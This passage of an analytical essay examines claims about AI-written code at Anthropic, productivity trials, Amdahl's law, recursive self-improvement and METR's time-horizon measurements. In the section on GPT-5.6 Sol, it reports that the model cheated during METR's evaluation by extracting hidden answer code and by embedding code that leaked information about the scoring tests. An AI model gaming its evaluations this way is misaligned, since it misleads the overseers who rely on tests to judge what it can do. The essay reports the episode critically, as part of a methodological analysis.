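That rise and the 80% share are odd together. If output in 2024 was 1, the new output is 8. If Claude wrote at least 80% of that, it wrote at least 6.4, which leaves up to 1.6 that Anthropic does not attribute to Claude. Claude wrote almost nothing in 2024, so engineers would now be producing up to 60% more code without Claude than they did then. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic says its engineers mostly direct and review, and one employee there had not written any code for about five months.

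Generated files and gaps in attribution are a likely explanation. If engineers now write half as much by hand as they did in 2024, their part is 0.5 out of 8, or about 6%. The other 14 points of the unattributed 20% would then be generated files and lines by Claude that the system missed. Claude's share could also be well above 80%, since the reported figure is "more than 80%". At 87.5%, the remainder would be 1, equal to all of 2024's output.

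This calculation is rough because the figures measure slightly different things. The share is for May and covers all code merged into the codebase. The eightfold rise is for the second quarter, which hadn't ended when Anthropic published the figure in June, and it describes the typical engineer, whose output may not have grown at the same rate as the total.

Anthropic also measures the rise against two baselines, 2021–2025 at the start of the post and 2024 alone further down. Output was already climbing in 2025, so including that year should raise the baseline and shrink the multiple. If output was flat through 2024 and averaged twice that level in 2025, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and an eightfold rise over 2024 would be about 6.7 times the five-year average.

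Some of the extra code is for tools and clean-up work that, according to Anthropic, its staff would never have got round to. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but they don't show that the company finished its planned work any sooner, because they raised Claude's share and the volume of code without doing any of the work that engineers had planned for that month.

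### Redwood's check on the 90% claim

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. News articles reported that answer, but when Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams, though "not uniformly".

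Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from October 2025, examined the claim using Amodei's public remarks, an Anthropic employee's statement at a conference and private conversations with staff. Redwood first decided that the prediction should cover the kind of code that employees write or might have written, as measured by what they merge. It excluded synthetic training data and code that an AI generates during its own training.

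Redwood judged the claim false on that reading. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the merged lines across the company and around 90% on a minority of teams. If one-off scripts were included, the share would probably have been closer to 90% than to 50%. These are informed estimates, since Redwood had no access to the repositories, but they are more useful than the claim they correct because Redwood defined what it was counting.

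Redwood also guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, although the formula above gives ten times the output if people write as much as before. Its reason was that AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code, which raises the share but adds little to what they achieve. Staff also raise the share by using the company's own tools as much as possible to learn how to get the most from them.

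Code can be sound and still not be worth much. A well-written viewer for experiment results will pass review even if nobody would have spent a day building it by hand. One reader objected in the comments that engineers at a good company answer for the quality of what they merge, and that he would be surprised if the gain were less than fourfold. His objection would be stronger if most of the new code replaced work engineers had already planned.

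Redwood's estimates describe the autumn of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic's models began to work on their own for longer, and the amount of code per engineer rose more steeply, so the guess of less than a twofold gain can't be assumed to hold for newer tools. The fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff poll came five months after that guess, though the company itself thought it somewhat high.

Anthropic has also done part of what Redwood asked for, which was to publish the number officially and explain what it covers. Redwood had expected the 90% prediction to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. In May 2026, 14 months after the prediction, the measured share was above 80%. The attribution system misses some lines, so Claude's true share of merged lines may have reached 90% by then, but the published figures can't confirm it.

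### What a high share is evidence of

A share of 80% is good evidence that engineers have adopted AI for most of their coding, and better evidence if the company lets them choose whether to use it. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Meta was aiming for a level similar to Google's by the middle of 2026. When managers set a target for AI use, a high share may partly reflect employees trying to meet it.

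A high share of merged code also shows that AI can write code that passes review, but how much that proves depends on the review. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they can merge, so Claude now checks code that Claude wrote. Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is useful for an automated check but would still have missed most of them.

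A low share of AI-written code is stronger evidence against research automation than a high share is for it. A company whose AI writes 5% of its code has almost certainly not automated its research, while a company at 80% may have done so or may only have good coding tools. Google DeepMind reported a share of more than 75% and, in the same document, no significant overall acceleration of its research.

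Companies could make the figure more informative by also reporting how much of the code survives, for example the proportion of merged lines still in place after three months. Suppose AI writes 800 of 1,000 merged lines, and engineers later delete or replace 40% of the AI's lines and 10% of their own. That leaves 480 lines by AI and 180 by people. The AI's share falls only from 80% to 73%, even though a third of the code is gone. Companies would therefore need to report survival rates separately from the share, with one rate for AI and one for people.

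Defect counts would show whether the extra code causes extra problems. Google has published a similar measure based on rollbacks, which are reversals of changes that caused problems. Pichai said that in the four weeks after Google launched Gemini 4 Argon, engineers submitted 30% more changes and rollbacks fell by a third, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*. If he meant the number of rollbacks, the rate per change fell by almost half. If he meant the rate, the number fell by only about 13%. Either would be a good result, but some faults take longer than four weeks to surface, and Google didn't compare AI-written changes with human-written ones. Mint notes that the figures don't isolate AI's contribution.

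The time people spend checking and repairing the AI's code also matters. If an engineer needs two hours to review a change that would have taken three hours to write, the AI has saved one hour, no matter how many of the lines it wrote. Anthropic hasn't published how many hours its engineers spend on review.

A code share reveals little about which work the AI does. Claude's 80% could include the most demanding parts of Anthropic's codebase or none of them. Anthropic does publish success rates by difficulty. On its most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and Anthropic doesn't link these rates to the lines of code it counts.

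OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows how much a breakdown by task can add. OpenAI estimated that its agents, working alone, succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its finished models. At that rate, AI could write most of the lines of code in those systems while people still had to step in on three out of four tasks.

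## Whether more code means faster research

Writing code is only part of AI research. Researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and review each other's work. If AI speeds up only the coding, research as a whole speeds up much less.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967, and the formula named after him applies to any process. Suppose a project takes 1 unit of time, and a fraction *p* of that time goes on work that becomes *s* times faster. That work now takes *p*/*s*, while the rest still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

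> speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose coding takes 40% of research time and AI makes coding ten times faster. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the old time, so it goes about 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 0.6 of the old time and go only about 1.67 times as fast.

The formula can also be used to check a claimed speedup. For a project to finish four times as fast, AI must remove three-quarters of the time it used to take. The work that AI speeds up must therefore have taken at least 75% of that time, or 83% if AI makes that work ten times faster instead of instant. Anyone who hears that research now goes four times as fast can ask what work used to fill that much of the researchers' time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that AI companies track how their researchers divide their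 time. These records would supply *p*, which otherwise has to be guessed.

Faster coding can also slow down the rest of the work. Suppose reviewing code takes 15% of research time, and the extra code doubles that review time. Coding now takes 4% of the original project time, review takes 30% and everything else takes 45%. The total is 79%, so the speed-up falls from 1.56 times to about 1.27 times.

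### Different work, parallel work and scarce computers

Amdahl's formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them on code. If AI makes coding ten times faster, she can finish the same work in 25.6 hours, which is 1.56 times as fast. But if she still spends 16 hours on code and 24 on everything else, she produces work that would once have taken 184 hours, 160 of them on code. She can then truthfully say that AI makes her 4.6 times as productive. That higher figure is a fair measure of her progress only if the extra code is worth as much as the code she would have written anyway.

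Running projects in parallel can raise the gain. Suppose each project needs four days of coding, which AI cuts to 0.4, and then six days of unattended training on a computer cluster. A researcher who does one project at a time finishes one every ten days without AI and every 6.4 days with it, which is 1.56 times as fast. If she instead codes the next project while the last one trains, and has plenty of machines, she can finish one every four days without AI and every 0.4 days with it. That is ten times as many projects, although each still takes 6.4 days from start to finish. But if each project builds on the result of the last, she can't start it early, and the gain is still 1.56 times.

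Scarce computing power can wipe out the gain. If the cluster can train only one model at a time, the researcher finishes a project every six days with or without AI, because even code written by hand is ready before the cluster is free. AI would then help only if it chose better experiments or reduced the computing time they need.

AI companies use a great deal of computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and the final training of its models only 10%. Running coding agents takes computing power that could otherwise go to experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Nobody knows how well extra labour,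 human or AI, can make up for a shortage of experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025, but their results were inconclusive.

### What staff believe and what trials measure

In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, the research staff's median estimate was a fourfold gain in output, not code. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the extra work that raised the figure for the researcher mentioned above to 4.6.

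Anthropic thought the estimate was somewhat high, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or what the question covered, and because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still considered it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff did their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

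METR had found the overestimation in a 2025 randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from the to-do lists of open-source projects they worked on, splitting large jobs into pieces of an hour or two. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The two groups of tasks should therefore have been about equally hard, so METR could attribute a difference in working time to AI.

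The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as usual, but their real speed was about 0.84 times the usual. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their estimated fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. Sincere estimates can be this far off, though the error may not carry over to other people and better tools.

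The 19% slowdown is now out of date. It came from a trial of a small group of people using early-2025 AI tools on large, mature projects they knew very well. The trial is still good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but it can't show how much it helps them today.

METR ran a later trial with tools from late 2025. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and that newly recruited developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR reports these speed-ups as "-18%" and "-4%", where the minus sign means less time, not a slowdown.

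The later trial was larger, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but it had a serious selection problem. According to the blog article *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, between 30% and 50% of the developers withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the rest, the trial will find no effect. Some developers also declined to take part, and METR had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once.

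METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). In a survey METR published in May 2026, technical workers put their own gain at between 1.4 and 2 times (Cunningham and colleagues). That is well below the figure from Anthropic's poll, but both rely on self-reports, which the first trial had shown to be unreliable.

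### Following the code downstream

Records of completed work avoid the problem of self-reports. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records supplied by a software company with several hundred engineers. They cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on the use of AI coding tools.

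Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company could have caused part of that rise, so he and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI use raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

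This estimate measures the effect of AI only if the adopters would have followed the same trend as their colleagues without it. The adopters' output showed no upward trend before they started, which supports that assumption. But developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, and some may have started just as they got a burst of easy work. Most of the 1.46 also comes from a link between output and accumulated AI use, and productive developers accumulate use faster whatever makes them productive.

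When He and colleagues instead estimated a single average jump in output at adoption, they got 22%. Two methods designed for people who adopt at different times gave 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these two methods understate an effect that grows with use. They are more confident that AI raised output than about how much.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to handle. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

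The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Lighter review could be riskier in AI research, because a bug in an experiment can produce a wrong result without causing a visible failure.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked developers' work through to released software. They combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

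| Stage of production | Output, as a multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

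These developers also chose when to adopt AI. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. With this comparison, anything else that changed over the year can look like an effect of AI. They used the same method on two coding tools without AI and found very small effects, so it's unlikely that developers simply adopt new tools when they are about to be busy.

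Self-selection explains the drop from commits to releases less easily than it explains the rise in commits, since a busy spell should raise both. But most developers rarely release software, and the study traces effects for only about 30 weeks after adoption, so some of the extra code may belong to releases that hadn't come out yet. The data also leave out private projects, which include nearly all the work of AI companies.

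Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a stricter version of Amdahl's argument. If the output of an early stage with weight *θ* in production becomes unlimited, output at the next stage can rise to at most (1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)) times its old level, where *σ* measures how easily more output from the early stage can replace human effort at the next one. At *σ* = 0.5, the limit is 1/(1 − *θ*), the same as in Amdahl's law, which is 1.67 for a stage with a weight of 40%. At their estimate of 0.25, the limit for the same stage is about 1.19, because more code is a poor substitute for the reviewing and testing that must follow.

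Both studies are good evidence that output can pile up waiting for the stages that people still control. But neither study observed AI research, and an AI laboratory can reorganise its work in ways that an ordinary software company doesn't, so the size of the loss there could be quite different.

### When the gains would feed on themselves

AI could speed up research once and then leave it at the new, faster pace. The more dramatic possibility is a loop in which better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster even when staff, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Whether that happens depends on three quantities:

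- the return to research, which is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% of growth in research effort (algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same capability);
- how much a more capable model adds to research effort;
- how much greater algorithmic efficiency adds to capability.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three is greater than one.

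Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of one, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Those 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort, which works out at about 15% a point.

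Cunningham and colleagues then compared this 15% threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. If the gain had since reached the fourfold increase reported in Anthropic's poll, each point would have added about 9%. Because that is below 15%, they concluded that the acceleration was probably not yet sustaining itself, though the loop seemed to be getting stronger.

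At the threshold, those 16 points would have brought a nearly twelvefold gain. Anthropic's staff estimated a gain of about that size in October, but they had a better model by then, so any such gain was spread over more than 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and other plausible inputs can reverse the result. They took the tripling of algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 estimate for the first stage of training. A 2026 estimate for the whole training process is a tenfold gain a year. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall below 8% a point, so 9% would exceed it.

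The average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If the gain went from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, research effort was doubling faster than the threshold requires.

Correcting for the role of people has the opposite effect. In another 2024 estimate, staff pay was about a third of the cost of developing models. If people contribute a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

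An acceleration that passes the threshold can still stall. If a piece of software uses a chip at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double its speed on that chip. The acceleration could also be limited to work that is easy to check, such as optimising code, while other abilities improve at the old pace. But holding computing power fixed ignores a second feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips.

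Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argued in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014) that the loop would be weak because creating a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. Suppose the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, and a team needs a year to build an AI twice as intelligent as itself. If research output is proportional to intelligence and each AI spends a year building its successor, the next three generations will be about 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7 times as intelligent as the team. Later generations will keep improving by smaller and smaller amounts, without ever reaching four times the team's intelligence.

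Naam's argument depends on how fast the difficulty grows, which he assumed and didn't measure. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady, which supports the general idea. But the example leaves out that AI systems doing research can also become more numerous and cheaper to run.

Anthropic takes the opposite view, arguing that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which is the kind of work Claude now does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, the company expects "compounding acceleration" as each researcher directs more and more work.

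Amdahl's law limits that argument. If people keep 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes 20 times as fast, which would be an enormous but one-time gain. For the gains to keep compounding, the part left to people has to keep shrinking.

Anthropic thinks more code may mean faster research, and has tested whether Claude can make some of the decisions that researchers make. It took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction and asked its models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier, was 51%. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If that 20% rises too, Anthropic will have a much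 stronger case that the human share of the work is shrinking.

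## What task-horizon trends show and where they stop

For the human share of AI research to keep shrinking, AI has to complete longer and harder tasks. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and plots it against each model's release date. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors searching METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off, and AI companies competing for the highest score.

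METR chooses the tasks and publishes the scores, so a company can't pick the metric after seeing the data, as it can with its own figures. METR also takes no money from the large AI companies, though they give it free computing credits. Even so, people often conclude more from the task horizons than METR measured.

### From timed people to a curve

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The tasks range from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, a person takes about 45 minutes to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, and about four hours to train a robust image model. Every task is self-contained, and software can score the result.

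METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no reliable times for a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

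Each model then attempts each task six to eight times. METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail and fits a logistic curve to the results. The predicted success rate starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted rate is 50%.

The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. They are commonly mistaken for the length of time a model can work alone, a reading that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a 12-hour horizon might therefore finish a 12-hour task in two hours, but it might also run for three days and fail.

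A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also doesn't count a series of short tasks as one long task, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

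METR also bases its task lengths on people who have never seen the task before, while an engineer at work usually knows the code and the history of the problem. A two-hour task on METR's scale is therefore one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and an experienced team member might need far less time.

METR (2026) published the first five horizons below in January. The sixth dates from after a correction in March, and its confidence interval comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

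| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
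| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

### The same model at higher success rates

METR describes each model's curve with two numbers, the 50% horizon *h* and a steepness *b*. For a task that takes people a time *t*, the curve gives:

> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Setting the chance of success to *p* and solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

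> horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*)

At 50% success the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is *h*. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so the horizon is shorter than *h*, and much shorter if the curve is flat (a small *b*).

On METR's older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.093, so (1/4)^(1/*b*) = 0.093 and *b* is about 0.58. With that value, the formula gives a 90% horizon of just under 7 minutes and a 99% horizon of just under 7 seconds. METR measured neither of these last two, so they only illustrate the formula.

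Horizons at very high success rates are hard to measure. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, wrote in a note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty. If scoring mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

The choice of success rate matters more than it used to. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap was nearly elevenfold for Opus 4.5 on the old suite, and still about tenfold for Opus 4.6 after the March correction. A company that quotes only the 50% figure therefore leaves out more than it would have in early 2025.

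Reading both horizons off one simple curve can also lower the headline figure, the 50% horizon, when a model does strictly better. In March 2026 METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter one.

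### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. It estimates the effect by repeatedly resampling its tasks and results at random and refitting the curve each time. On the old suite, this gave a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5's time horizon. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

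When METR replaced its old task suite with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had its horizon fall by 57%, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation. METR has published about 15% of the suite. When it left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over 7, mostly because of a handful of machine-learning problems that the model had solved almost every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the published tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just good at this kind of problem.

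Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, only five take 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and the best models now fail very few. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its May 2026 estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview reflects the limit of the test as well as the model's ability.

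The human times are uncertain too. METR had successfully timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. It calculates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Some of the longest tasks in the suite have therefore probably been overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this could cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure how large the correction should be.

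Another correction, in the opposite direction, makes the horizons longer. METR leaves out the times of people who failed a task, although someone who gives up after eight hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. Kwa defends the choice by saying that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the failed attempts included and got horizons 28% to 47% longer.

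METR also found a mistake in its own fitting procedure, which penalized steep curves and so made all the fitted curves slightly too flat. On 3 March 2026, METR removed the penalty's effect, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6, which METR had published less than two weeks earlier, fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version.

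That protection fails if the errors are concentrated in the long tasks, which only recent models can do. Horizons rose from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in a little under a year, doubling about every 97 days. If the longest tasks really take half as long as METR thinks, and correcting this brings Opus 4.6 down to 6 hours while leaving Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1, the doubling time becomes about 134 days. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham raised this problem, and that it could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

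### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it.

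METR had to decide how to score those attempts, and the horizon depended almost entirely on the decision. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the three results:

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| As if they had never happened | 71 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, a gap that would take roughly 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. The effect is so large because the suite has few long tasks, and a model's failures on them bring its curve down to 50%. If some of those failures are counted as successes, the curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task in the suite. Discarding those attempts instead removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the confidence interval for the middle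 value runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five working years.

The usual rule, which counts these attempts as failures, may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It also relied on other evidence when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and couldn't fully automate AI research.

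Depending on how METR counts cheating attempts, the model's time horizon can be above 270 hours or below that of Opus 4.6, so a promoter and a sceptic could truthfully report very different figures. Anyone who compares horizons across models needs to know how many attempts METR detected and how it counted them.

### How the starting date changes a forecast

METR's estimate of how quickly task horizons double depends on the period measured. The doubling time is 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

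Forecasters often ask when the horizon will reach a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. Getting there from Opus 4.6's 12 hours takes a 13.9-fold increase, or about 3.8 doublings. The answer then depends on the period chosen:

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 12 to 167 hours | Date, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 24.5 months | February 2028 |
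| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 16.4 months | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 11.1 months | January 2027 |

All three forecasts use METR's data and the same simple method. A longer period includes more models, so one unusual result has less influence. A shorter one is better if companies changed how they build models, and there is some reason to think they did. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about threefold before, and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of the computing budget. On that view, companies have been getting quick gains from a method that started with little computing, and they can't keep multiplying its computing budget at the same rate.

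The starting horizon adds as much uncertainty as the doubling time. If horizons double every 131 days, reaching 167 hours takes about 22 months from a starting horizon of 5 hours and about 6 months from 66 hours. Both starting points are within the confidence interval for Opus 4.6.

The success rate also changes the forecast. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was roughly 70 minutes, and reaching 167 hours from there takes about 7.2 doublings. Even at 89 days per doubling, that is 21 months instead of 11. Readers can't check a headline that AI will do "a month of work" by some date unless it gives both the success rate and the starting date of the trend.

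The original study extended its long-run trend to forecast a one-month horizon in about 2030. Kwa thinks it predicted the rate of growth well, and he considers that rate more important than any particular model's horizon.

### Tasks that suit machines

One criticism of the chart is that companies can train their models to score better on it without ever seeing METR's tasks. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that software can grade automatically, and METR's tasks are of that kind. A company that trains on thousands of similar problems will raise its models' time horizons, but the models may not improve as much at work that is harder to grade.

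Kwa largely accepts this. He writes that anything software can grade can also be used for training. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, he says, METR would have to create more realistic tasks than the laboratories create for training, which is hard. He also acknowledges a possible selection bias, because METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two.

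Time horizons are also growing outside METR's own suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks and found horizons doubling every two to six months in mathematics, science questions and competitive programming. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were growing at a similar rate but were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. Most of these domains also have answers that software can check, so the comparison is weak evidence about work without such answers.

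A second criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin uses METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work to argue that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace human workers. No task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. METR's results support part of his case. The models it tested did worse on messier tasks in the original study, and in later work models did substantially worse when METR judged the result as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

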